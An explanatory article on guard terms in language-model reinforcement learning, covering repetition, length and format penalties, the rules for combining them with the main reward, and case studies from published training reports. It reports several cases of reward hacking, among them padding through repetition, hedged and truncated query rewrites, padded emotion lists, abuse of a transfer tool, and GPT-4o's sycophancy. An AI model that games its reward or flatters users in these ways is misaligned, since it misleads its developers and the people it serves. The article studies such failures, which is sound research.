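# Guard terms in reward functions: penalties added to stop degenerate policies

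## What guard terms are and how they are attached to a reward

A guard term is an extra criterion that developers add to the reward of a reinforcement learning system to stop one kind of bad behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the system produces an output, a scoring rule turns that output into a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If a useless behaviour scores well, the algorithm makes that more likely too. Language models have learned in this way to repeat themselves endlessly, pad their answers and break the format their developers wanted. Developers usually respond by adding a penalty for the unwanted behaviour.

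### Policies, rewards and training

A policy is the rule a trained system uses to choose its outputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat that learns when to switch on a heater. Its policy maps the room temperature to "on" or "off", and the thermostat earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. For a language model, the policy is the model itself. It receives a prompt, writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and usually gets a single reward for the whole response.

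That reward comes from one of two places. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its score serves as the reward. With a verifiable reward, a program computes the reward by running a check, such as matching the answer to a known solution or running unit tests on code. The check is hard to fool on what it tests, but it tests only a small part of the response. For example, a program that compares final answers gives full marks to a correct number even if the working above it is gibberish.

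In both cases the developers train on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true objective, which is what they want. Any mismatch between the two is called misspecification.

To turn scores into learning, the algorithm computes an advantage for each response, which measures how much better it did than expected. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that response more probable in future and a negative one makes them less probable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gets its expectation from the model's other attempts. The model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and response $i$, with reward $r_i$, receives the advantage

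$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the response gets the same advantage. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an additional network to predict the reward, and GRPO saves the memory that this network would occupy.

Suppose a model writes four responses to a maths problem and the first two are correct. The rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If a guard term subtracts 0.4 from the second response's reward because the response repeats itself, the advantages become roughly 1.41, 0.47, −0.94 and −0.94. Training still reinforces the repetitive response, but much less than the other correct one.

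Only differences within the group count, so a penalty that all four responses incur equally has no effect. For the same reason, adding 1 for good format has the same effect as subtracting 1 for bad format. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also make a small penalty count as much as a large one. If all four responses are wrong and one of them loses 0.1 for repetition, that one gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. A penalty of 0.01 would produce practically the same figures. Lambert points out a corresponding distortion for correctness, with larger advantages on questions that nearly every response gets right or nearly every response gets wrong. The weight on a guard term is therefore a poor guide to its effect on prompts where the main reward does not vary.

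### From an imperfect proxy to a degenerate policy

Reinforcement learning is a strong optimiser and will reinforce whatever raises the score. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true objective, or that harm it. A degenerate policy is one that scores well through behaviour that is useless for the task. Lambert gives two examples from RLHF: long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and rare tokens that a model repeats because an accident of the reward model's training gives them high scores. Typically, the training reward keeps climbing while output quality peaks and then falls.

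*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo et al., 2025) describes training a version of the open model Llama 3.1 8B to reason at length about maths problems, with a reward that depended on correctness and length. A correct answer scored between 2 (very short) and 1 (very long). A very short wrong answer scored −10, and the penalty shrank towards zero as the response approached the length limit. Reaching the limit scored −10. This reward was meant to encourage longer thinking on problems the model could not yet solve.

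With enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. This raised its reward on questions it couldn't answer, because a wrong answer scores −5 at half the maximum length and almost 0 just short of the maximum, regardless of its content. Yeo and colleagues counted the word "alternatively," as a rough sign that the model was trying another approach, and the word became less frequent at the same time. They responded by adding a guard term, a penalty on repeated phrases.

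### What separates a guard from its neighbours

The main reward is the term that represents the task. In *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a model for medical multiple-choice questions, it is an accuracy term worth 1 for the right option and 0 otherwise. The reward also has terms for format, length and repetition. Removing the accuracy term would leave the model with no medical task to learn, while removing the repetition penalty would only give it another way to cheat at the same task. A length term can be harder to classify, since developers may want short answers because they cost less to produce as well as to prevent padding.

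A guard in this sense is also narrower than the KL penalty, which most RLHF systems include. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. With $r_\theta$ for the reward model's score, $\pi$ for the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model it started from, the penalised reward is

$$r = r_\theta - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

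where a larger $\lambda$ holds the policy closer to its starting point. GRPO normally puts this penalty directly into the training loss rather than the reward, with much the same purpose. The KL penalty is a guard against all drift, good or bad. It grows when the policy favours text that the starting model finds improbable, so it offers little protection against a fault that the starting model already has.

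*Typhoon OCR 2* (Nonesung, Nitarach and colleagues, 2026) started from such a model. The system converts images of documents into structured text, and after supervised training (imitation of reference answers) its larger version got stuck in repetition loops on about 10 of 320 benchmark pages. A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards that behaviour. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and specific guards against repetition and unfinished output cut the figure to about 2 pages, although the developers did not measure each term's contribution. *Gazal-R1* instead set the KL coefficient to zero and used specific guards.

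Decoding-time repetition penalties, by contrast, apply while the finished model is writing. They lower the probability of tokens that have already appeared, which changes how the system samples from the model without changing the model itself. *LZ Penalty* (2025) proposes one and shows why people want them with a screenshot of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stuck in a loop inside the code editor Cursor. When Nonesung and colleagues tried a simple penalty of this kind on an earlier version of their model, the number of looping pages fell only from 64 to 56. They also note that it can discourage legitimate repetition, such as the same digit in several cells of a table.

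A guard term in the reward can change the model itself, but only if the bad behaviour appears in the training samples. Nonesung and colleagues measured how often their supervised model hit the length cap at different settings of temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. The rate was 13.1% with no randomness, 5.3% at a temperature of 0.8, and 1.4% at 1.0. Early training runs at 1.0 did not reduce looping, and the developers settled on 0.8, partly so that the samples would include some failures to penalise. Other settings also differed between those runs, so temperature may not be the whole explanation.

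### Three common guards

Repetition penalties usually count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. *HAPO* (2025), on training models to reason concisely, tests a version that computes the share of a response $y$ taken up by repeated runs, with $n = 3$:

$$g_{\text{rep}}(y) = \frac{\text{number of tokens in repeated } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of tokens in } y}$$

This gives one number for the whole response, whereas Yeo and colleagues penalize individual tokens. Their algorithm reads through the response, keeps a list of every n-gram so far, and assigns a fixed penalty to each token of any n-gram already on the list. With $n = 3$, it would penalize the last three words of "the cat sat the cat sat". A token that belongs to several overlapping repeats is penalized only once. Yeo and colleagues used runs of 40 tokens and a penalty of 0.05 per token, and found that penalizing the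 repeated tokens worked better than applying a single penalty to the whole response. They trained with PPO, which can treat each token separately. Standard GRPO cannot use per-token penalties because it computes a single advantage for each response. The choice of $n$ matters because ordinary mathematical prose repeats three-token runs all the time but very rarely repeats a run of 40.

A common length penalty comes from DAPO, a 2025 refinement of GRPO. Mintlify hosts a copy of the software documentation that describes it. Let $|y|$ be the length of the response, $L_{\max}$ the maximum length and $L_{\text{cache}}$ the width of a buffer zone below the maximum:

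$$R_{\text{len}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\ \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & \text{if } L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\ -1 & \text{if } |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

With a maximum of 16,000 tokens and a buffer of 4,000, a response of 12,000 tokens receives no penalty and one of 14,000 receives a penalty of 0.5. The gradual increase gives the model a signal before the full penalty applies, whereas a simple cut-off would treat two responses just either side of the limit quite differently.

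Format checks are simpler still. The one in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a popular training library, tests whether the model has enclosed its reasoning between the opening and closing tags reserved for it:

$$R_{\text{fmt}}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ matches the required pattern} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The check does not depend on what the reasoning contains. TRL also includes a length penalty, and ModelScope's SWIFT library has built-in accuracy, format, length and repetition functions, so adding another guard takes little work.

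### Four ways to combine a guard with the main reward

After choosing a guard, developers must decide how to trade it off against the task. Below, $R(y)$ is the main reward for a response $y$, $g(y)$ is the amount of unwanted behaviour in that response, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over responses from the policy $\pi$.

In a weighted sum, each guard has a fixed price $w_k$:

$$r(y) = R(y) - w_1 g_1(y) - \dots - w_m g_m(y)$$

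This is the default rule, and the four-response example above uses it. The weights determine how much of one term offsets a given amount of another. If a correct answer adds 1 and the worst possible repetition subtracts 0.5, a correct answer full of repetition still scores higher than a wrong answer with none.

A constraint replaces the price with a limit $d_k$ on the average amount of each behaviour:

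$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[g_k(y)] \le d_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

The usual way to train under a constraint is to subtract $\lambda g(y)$ from the reward and keep adjusting $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier. $\lambda$ rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy is within it. At any moment the reward looks like a weighted sum, but the algorithm adjusts the weight to meet a limit the developers chose.

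A lexicographic ordering ranks the criteria strictly, as a dictionary sorts by the first letter before it looks at the second. With the guard on top and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_1} \ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(y)], \quad \text{where } \ \Pi_1 = \{\pi : \mathbb{E}_\pi[g(y)] \le \min_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[g(y)] + \varepsilon\}$$

A guard term can be ranked above the main reward, which then counts only among policies that are best, or nearly best, on the guard. The limit on the guard depends on the best achievable result, whereas in a constraint the developers set it themselves. If the main reward were ranked first, the guard would do little more than break ties.

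A gate gives credit for the main reward only when the response passes a test:

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} R(y) & \text{if } g(y) \le d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A gate resembles a constraint, but it applies to each response separately. Every response with a terrible loop loses its credit, even if such loops are rare enough for the policy's average to satisfy a constraint.

Real rewards often mix these forms. Nonesung and colleagues use a gate that gives zero to any response that reaches the length cap unfinished. Other responses get a task score, reduced by 10% for each type of structural fault, including heavy repetition, up to 40%. A response with a task score of 0.9 and two types of fault ends up with 0.72. Because the deduction multiplies the score, a response that fails the task completely earns nothing for good structure, whereas it could earn a format bonus if the terms were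 summed. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gates the guard term instead of the task score, applying its length term only to correct answers and then adding the result to the accuracy reward.

### Two open questions

The more technical of the two disputes about guard terms is over which rule to use to combine them with the reward. A weighted sum is easy to write, but someone has to guess the weights. Constraints and strict orderings let developers state their priorities more directly, but they make training harder, and whether they produce better policies is an empirical question.

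The other dispute is about whether a long list of guards conceals misspecification. *Gazal-R1* added a repetition penalty because the model had begun repeating phrases to collect the length reward, which was there because training on accuracy alone can make responses too long. Neither addition fixed the accuracy check, which gave full marks to correct options that the model had reached through faulty medical reasoning. Each guard may be a sensible repair to a basically sound measure, but a stack of them can also remove the loops and padding from which the developers would have learned that their main reward was wrong.

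## What developers report adding, and why

Most of what outsiders know about guard terms comes from developers' own training reports. These reports show which terms developers chose and usually what prompted them, but developers also chose what to measure and publish. Guard terms have been used since the first attempts to train language models on human preferences, but none covered the worst fault in one of those early systems.

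### Early rules at OpenAI and Meta

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue stories in a particular style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. They wanted their human labelers to compare complete sentences, so they required a period between tokens 16 and 24 of a story continuation and a line break between tokens 55 and 75 of a summary. In training, any output that broke the rule received a fixed reward of −1 instead of the reward model's score. This gate was fairly mild, because they had scaled the reward model so that the starting model's outputs averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a bad enough continuation could score below −1 even if it followed the rule.

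The developers also used a KL penalty. Its weight was fixed for the summaries. For the story tasks, they chose a target distance from the starting model and adjusted the weight during training, raising it when the policy was farther away than the target and lowering it when the policy was closer. A Lagrange multiplier works in much the same way.

Despite all this, after training on 60,000 human comparisons, the summarizer copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Their instructions were to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy, but did not mention copying.

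Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. They judged 29 of 30 news summaries from this model accurate, against 19 of 30 from a model trained on reference summaries. The other is that labelers may have relied on copying as a quick check, because it is much easier to spot than a subtle error. A penalty would have stopped the copying either way, but it might also have made the summaries less accurate if the first explanation is right, and it would have left the careless labeling in place if the second is right.

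Meta's developers faced a different problem, a conflict between two things they wanted. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a chat model trained with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because a single model had to learn both when to help and when to refuse. With $R_s$ for the safety score and $R_h$ for the helpfulness score, the combined reward was

$$R_c(y) = \begin{cases} R_s(y) & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s(y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

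Under this rule, helpfulness cannot make up for a very low safety score, as it could in a weighted sum. But the threshold misses many unsafe responses. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but these made up only 55% of all the unsafe responses. The tags cover some of the rest, since Meta applied them to prompts likely to provoke unsafe answers. If an unsafe response to an untagged prompt scores just above 0.15 for safety, it still earns its full helpfulness reward.

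### Format, language and length in reasoning models

Developers added new guards when they began using verifiable rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models that learned to reason about maths and code. The first, R1-Zero, had two equally weighted reward terms, one for a correct answer and one for enclosing its reasoning in the required tags. The developers avoided reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies hack such models in large-scale training. R1-Zero became a strong problem solver, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

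For R1, the developers added a language-consistency reward to the total:

$$R_{\text{lang}}(y) = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

where both counts cover the model's reasoning. A response that reasons half in the wrong language therefore scores 0.5 less than a fully consistent one. In DeepSeek's own ablation, a comparison of training with and without the term, this reward slightly reduced performance. The developers kept it because people find the result easier to read. Mixed-language reasoning was not a degenerate policy in the strict sense, since it seems to have helped the model a little. The term added something the developers wanted and the accuracy check did not measure.

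R1's final training stage used reward models for general questions, and longer training on their scores led to reward hacking. Instead of adding a guard term, DeepSeek included those scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

Other teams soon copied the format reward. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication attempts, developers typically give 1 for the correct format and 0 or −1 for anything else. The survey also cites a replication in which the model quickly learned the format with only a good prompt and an accuracy reward, and warns that format rewards can themselves lead to reward hacking.

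*FEVO* (2025), on a model for financial reasoning, uses much harsher values. A badly formatted response scores −2, and the developers do not check its answer. A well-formatted response scores 2 if it is right and −1.5 if it is wrong, so a correct answer without the proper tags scores below a wrong answer with them. Mixing languages subtracts only 0.5, so a correct answer in two languages still scores well above a wrong one in a single language.

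Many developers limit response length with DAPO's penalty, which increases gradually as a response approaches the maximum length. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), a paper on training a model to search within different budgets, weights accuracy at 0.5, tool use at 0.3, format at 0.15 and length at 0.05. Since the length term runs from 0 to −1, an overlong response loses at most 0.05, a tenth of the reward for a correct answer.

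The medical model *Gazal-R1* also started with DAPO's penalty. Average response length fell from about 1,428 tokens to 245, then rose to 465. The developers thought 465 tokens reasonable for multiple-choice questions, but some of the shorter answers were badly written and seemed to contain invented facts. They concluded that the penalty was too blunt and replaced it with a length reward, which later led them to add a repetition penalty.

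Even with all these terms in place, training went wrong again around step 526, when the model began putting double asterisks around nearly every word and adding meaningless filler. It recovered with further training. The developers partly credit their reward design, but they had no comparison run without it. If they had added an asterisk penalty at step 527, the same recovery would have looked like proof that the penalty worked.

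Reports on the largest models tend to give less detail. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) offers three levels of reasoning effort. DeepSeek trained specialist models for each level with a different length penalty and context window, then merged its specialists into a single model. The account of this training omits the size of the penalties. The length penalty mainly sets how much computation a user gets, and only incidentally guards against padding.

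DeepSeek also found a source of length bias outside the reward. Its training jobs are sometimes interrupted, and short responses are more likely to finish before that happens. If the system restarted every unfinished response, the completed samples would contain too many short ones, and the model would learn to write shorter responses. The engineers avoided this by saving each token as the model produced it, so interrupted responses could resume where they stopped. A developer who saw responses getting shorter but didn't know why might have added a bonus for longer ones.

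### Two exploits in a video search engine

The most detailed account of a guard in a working product comes from TikTok. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that rewrites search queries. When someone searches just after watching a video, the model uses that video to make the query more specific. For example, it might turn "How do I fix it", typed after a clip about bicycle chains, into a query about repairing a chain.

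There is no correct rewrite to compare against, so the reward relies on the search engine's own relevance model, which scores how well a query matches a video. $S_{\text{pos}}$ is the average score for videos that users clicked, $S_{\text{neg}}$ the average for videos they saw and ignored, and $S_{\text{rand}}$ the average for five random videos. Apart from upper and lower limits, the original reward was

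$$r_{\text{base}} = \frac{S_{\text{pos}}^{1.1}}{S_{\text{neg}}} \left(\frac{S_{\text{pos}}}{S_{\text{rand}}}\right)^{0.05}$$

A rewrite scores well if it matches the clicked videos better than the others.

During a pilot, the average rewrite slowly grew longer over the weeks, and the share that hit the 30-token limit rose sharply, while the reward measures kept improving. Wen and colleagues found two separate causes.

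One degenerate policy was hedging, in which the model had learned to append clauses covering several things the user might have meant. The relevance model gives slightly higher scores to queries that share more words with a video, and the clicked videos tended to cover more topics than the ignored ones, so the extra clauses raised $S_{\text{pos}}$ more than $S_{\text{neg}}$.

The other was the length limit. The relevance model received only the first 30 tokens of each rewrite, as it would in the live product. A rewrite cut off mid-sentence could still earn a good score, and the reward did not distinguish it from one that ended properly.

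Wen and colleagues added a factor for each. With $L$ for the length in tokens and $c$ equal to 1 if the limit cut the rewrite off and 0 otherwise:

$$r = r_{\text{base}} \times \min\!\left(\frac{25}{L},\, 1\right)^{0.05} \times 0.98^{\,c}$$

The first factor discourages hedging by discounting rewrites longer than 25 tokens, and the second discounts truncated rewrites. Both discounts are small. With both applied, a truncated rewrite of 30 tokens keeps about 97% of its reward. Wen and colleagues intended each rewrite to lose little, but the losses to add up if the whole policy drifted towards long outputs. The training method probably also helped the discounts take effect. For each query, it samples 30 rewrites and trains the model to prefer the two best to the two worst. When scores are close, even a small discount can change which rewrites end up in those groups.

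To test the change, they trained the model twice on the same week of data, once with the two factors and once without, and evaluated both versions on the following week.

| Measure | Without the factors | With the factors |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share cut off at the limit | 82% | 38% |
| Score on clicked videos ($S_{\text{pos}}$) | 0.374 | 0.394 |

This is good evidence that the two factors together reduced verbosity, but it cannot show how much each contributed. The rise in $S_{\text{pos}}$ is harder to explain. If hedging had been inflating that score, less hedging should have lowered it. The shorter rewrites may have been better, or the difference may be noise between two training runs.

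The penalty made long rewrites a less effective way to exploit the relevance model's preference for broad wording, but it did not correct that preference, and a short rewrite stuffed with keywords would incur no extra penalty. Wen and colleagues therefore kept several checks outside the reward. Each week's new model had to improve on three reward measures and stay within set limits on four others, including length and truncation. Over five months they trained 20 candidates and rejected four. Three of those four had passed the reward measures and failed only on the others.

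### Padding and early stopping in other systems

Length penalties often compensate for a scoring rule that rewards extra output. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) used a deliberately simple rule of this kind, which rewarded a model if a certain film quotation appeared anywhere in its output. They added a length penalty to prevent "rambling", since the rule alone does not penalize text around the quotation.

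Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, met the problem in a model that watches a video of a person and lists the emotions on show. The standard score for this task ignores synonyms, so redundant words cost nothing, while every additional guess may match the reference list. The model responded with long lists of emotion words. Lian and colleagues tried multiplying the accuracy reward by one of three factors whenever the number of predicted words $n$ exceeded the number of reference words $m$:

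$$\frac{1}{n-m+1}, \qquad \frac{m}{n}, \qquad \frac{\log m}{\log n}$$

When the model predicts six words and the reference has two, the three penalty factors leave 20%, 33% and 39% of the reward. All three stopped the long lists. The benchmark score was 68.39 with no penalty and 67.60, 67.79 and 68.05 with the three factors, in the same order. The harshest factor also made the reward deteriorate during training. The benchmark uses the same scoring method that had encouraged the padding, so part of the small drop may be points the model should not have had.

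Two months earlier, in *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had also multiplied an emotion-matching score by a length penalty to prevent reward hacking. Their reward had six weighted terms. Both teams kept the flawed score and applied a penalty to it. That is understandable, because a new score would have made their results hard to compare with earlier work, but it leaves later teams to find the same fix themselves.

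The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) makes the clearest case for multiplying the quality score by a length penalty instead of adding a bonus for brevity. A large bonus can make up for poor quality. For example, an answer with a quality score of 0.3 and a bonus of 0.5 beats a longer answer with a quality score of 0.7. If developers scale the quality score down instead, the bad answer can never earn more than 0.3. The system also sets a separate length budget for each input, based on the shorter end of the model's own acceptable responses to it. Reasoning beyond the budget reduces the reward, but cutting further below it earns nothing extra, which limits the incentive to drop necessary evidence.

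*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a controller that decides when a model should stop thinking. If only overspending were penalized, the controller could avoid the penalty by stopping early on questions it had not solved, so the developers added a penalty for stopping on a wrong answer with budget left over. A correct answer scores 1, falling to $1 - \alpha$ as overspending grows. A wrong answer scores 0, falling to $-\alpha$ with either overspending or unused budget, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Deviations of up to 10% from the budget are not penalized.

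The table compares the 2026 terms whose form or size the developers specify.

| Source | Problem | Term added | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Hedging and truncated rewrites, seen in a pilot | Two multiplying factors | About 3% off for a truncated rewrite of 30 tokens |
| Lian and colleagues | Long lists of emotion words, seen in the trained model | One multiplying factor; three versions tried | 61% to 80% off for six words against two |
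| *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering* | Overthinking, and giving up early as a foreseeable response to the first penalty | Charges for overspending and for wrong answers with unused budget | Up to $\alpha$, against 1 for a correct answer |
| *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* | Overlong reasoning, and the risk that brevity outweighs quality | Discount on length above a budget for each input | Grows with the excess, up to a cap |
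| *One Policy, Any Budget* | Excessively long responses | DAPO's length penalty | Up to 0.05, against 0.5 for a correct answer |

The sizes of these penalties vary enormously, with little sign of a shared method for choosing them. Developers added some of them to prevent failures they had only predicted. That may be sensible engineering, but a guard's presence in a recipe does not show that the failure would have occurred without it.

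### Changing the reward itself

Some developers respond to hacking by repairing the task. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained models on TravelPlanner, a trip-planning test whose original scoring checked a set of easy requirements before the hard ones. Policies collapsed into undesired behaviour under this scoring. Penaloza and colleagues tied each easy requirement to the hard one it belonged with; for example, the new scoring checked dietary restrictions immediately after the model booked a restaurant.

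On a second test, which simulates customer service, the developers' models repeatedly exploited a tool for transferring the customer to a human agent, so the developers removed the tool. Penalizing transfers would have required them to decide how many were legitimate. Removing the tool made the task less realistic, since real agents sometimes should hand a customer over.

Adding a reward term can also weaken protection that developers already had. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened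 its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The episode matters to anyone adding a guard term, even though the ratings were not one, because each new term in a weighted sum reduces the relative influence of the others, including any that were preventing a problem unnoticed. OpenAI's standard evaluations and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it rests on the company's own diagnosis, without published weights or a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings.

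### Trial and error, and missing comparisons

Few developers explain how they arrived at their weights. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of a small group of reinforcement learning practitioners had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) applied eight simple sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. Both papers concern reinforcement learning outside language models, but the recipes above also look like products of trial and error.

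An ablation can show whether a term has any effect. Developers have published few ablations of format rewards, and the results differ. *DeepDive* (2025), on a web search agent, reports accuracy about two points higher with a strict format reward, on a test where the model without it stayed near 8%. In *STVG-R1* (2026), which trains a model to locate objects in videos, removing the format reward made almost no difference because the starting model already used the required tags. *Search-P1* (2026), on another search agent, compares two penalties for bad formatting. Giving zero to every badly formatted response left the model with almost no reward early in training, and a softer penalty let it learn much faster.

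These results are compatible if the value of a format term depends on how often the starting model breaks the format. Developers tend to copy whole reward recipes, so they may keep a term that was essential for an earlier model but is useless for the new one. Lian and colleagues found that rewarding both accuracy and format worked better than rewarding accuracy alone, but that using all five of their rewards at once made performance worse.

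Failed guards are harder to find, since a developer who tries a penalty and drops it has little reason to write it up. One exception is *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), which tried explicit length penalties at two weightings. Both times, the model learned to produce very short, truncated outputs, and its accuracy fell to zero. The paper included this failure because it supported the alternative, a fixed token budget that several problems share. *Gazal-R1* similarly reported its trouble with DAPO's penalty to explain the length reward that replaced it. A penalty that failed and led to nothing better would probably not have appeared in either report, so the success rate of published guards is a poor measure of how often guards work.

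## Theory: what weighted sums, constraints and lexicographic orderings can each achieve

Developers seldom explain why they added a guard term to the reward instead of setting a limit or ranking the criteria. The choice matters even when every measurement is accurate and training works perfectly, because each of these three rules can select a different option from the same set.

### One example under four rules

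Suppose a model can answer a set of maths problems by writing a long solution, reasoning briefly, or guessing without any working. The guard rewards short responses, which has the same effect here as penalizing long ones. The figures below are invented.

| Policy | Correct | Brief | Correct and brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long solution | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Short reasoning | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Bare guess | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

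The developers would like short reasoning. The bare guess is the degenerate policy that a badly set guard could produce.

In a weighted sum, each policy scores its correct rate plus $w$ times its brief rate. The long solution scores 0.7, short reasoning scores $0.5 + 0.6w$, and the bare guess scores $0.1 + w$. The long solution scores highest when $w$ is below 1/3, short reasoning when $w$ is between 1/3 and 1, and the bare guess when $w$ is above 1. A guard with a weight of 0.2 therefore changes nothing, while one with a weight of 1.2 cuts the model's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.1. Any weight between 1/3 and 1 gives the same result, but the developers would have to know all six rates to work out that range in advance.

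Suppose they instead maximize correctness subject to a brief rate of at least 0.5. Always writing the long solution violates this constraint, while always using short reasoning satisfies it with a brief rate of 0.6. The best policy writes the long solution one time in six and uses short reasoning otherwise. Its brief rate is $\frac{5}{6} \times 0.6 = 0.5$ and its correct rate is $\frac{5}{6} \times 0.5 + \frac{1}{6} \times 0.7 = 0.533$, slightly above the 0.5 from short reasoning alone.

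The Lagrange multiplier for this constraint is 1/3, because switching from long solutions to short reasoning lowers the correct rate by 0.2 and raises the brief rate by 0.6. Lowering the required brief rate by 0.03 would therefore raise the correct rate by 0.01. But if the developers use 1/3 as a fixed weight, long solutions, short reasoning and every mixture of the two score 0.7, so the weighted sum does not favour the 5:1 mixture over a model that is never brief.

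A strict lexicographic ordering picks the long solution if correctness comes first and the bare guess if brevity comes first. The lower criterion has no influence because no two policies tie on the higher one. If correctness comes first with a tolerance of 0.2, the ordering allows every policy with correctness of at least 0.5 and picks the briefest of these, short reasoning. If brevity comes first with a tolerance of 0.5, the ordering gives the same 5:1 mixture as the constraint.

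Finally, the developers could add a gate that credits brevity only when the answer is correct. Short reasoning then scores $0.5 + 0.3w$ and the bare guess $0.1 + 0.1w$. Short reasoning still needs a weight above 2/3 to beat the long solution. But it beats the bare guess at any weight, so the developers can no longer set the weight too high. This depends on guesses usually being wrong. On multiple-choice questions with three options, a guess would be right a third of the time, and the bare guess would win again at weights above 5.

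### Turning a constraint into a weight that moves

The Lagrangian is a formula that connects constraints to weighted sums. With $C(\pi)$ for a policy's correct rate, $B(\pi)$ for its brief rate and $d$ for the required brief rate, it is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = C(\pi) + \lambda \, (B(\pi) - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $L$ that any policy can reach. This is the dual function. A policy that satisfies the constraint has $B(\pi) \ge d$, so its correct rate can't exceed $D(\lambda)$, whatever $\lambda$ is. The lowest value of $D$ is the tightest of these ceilings. In the example, with $d = 0.5$,

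$$D(\lambda) = \max(0.7 - 0.5\lambda, \;\; 0.5 + 0.1\lambda, \;\; 0.1 + 0.5\lambda)$$

which is lowest at $\lambda = 1/3$, where it equals 0.533. That is exactly the correct rate of the best mixture. When developers can choose among all randomized policies, the ceiling and the best achievable value always coincide in this way, provided that some policy beats the threshold with room to spare.

Training methods look for this point by adjusting the multiplier as they go:

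$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0, \; \lambda - \eta \, (B(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. Decreases in the multiplier matter as much as increases. If developers raise the penalty after each relapse and never lower it, its weight in the example will eventually exceed 1 and the policy will guess.

*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) points out that a fixed penalty is the special case in which the step size for updating $\lambda$ is zero. The term $-\lambda d$ is then constant and doesn't affect which policy scores highest, so the threshold $d$ can be dropped, leaving an ordinary weighted sum.

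Some work described as constrained optimization actually uses a fixed weighted sum. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a system that picks examples to put in a language model's prompt so that the model will use an updated fact. They frame the task as a constrained problem in which the update should also work for paraphrased questions and leave neighbouring facts alone. But both multipliers are fixed, and the reward contains no threshold for either requirement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not solve a constrained program. Their method may still work well, but it doesn't guarantee that either requirement will be met.

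### Szepesvári's objection to fixed weights

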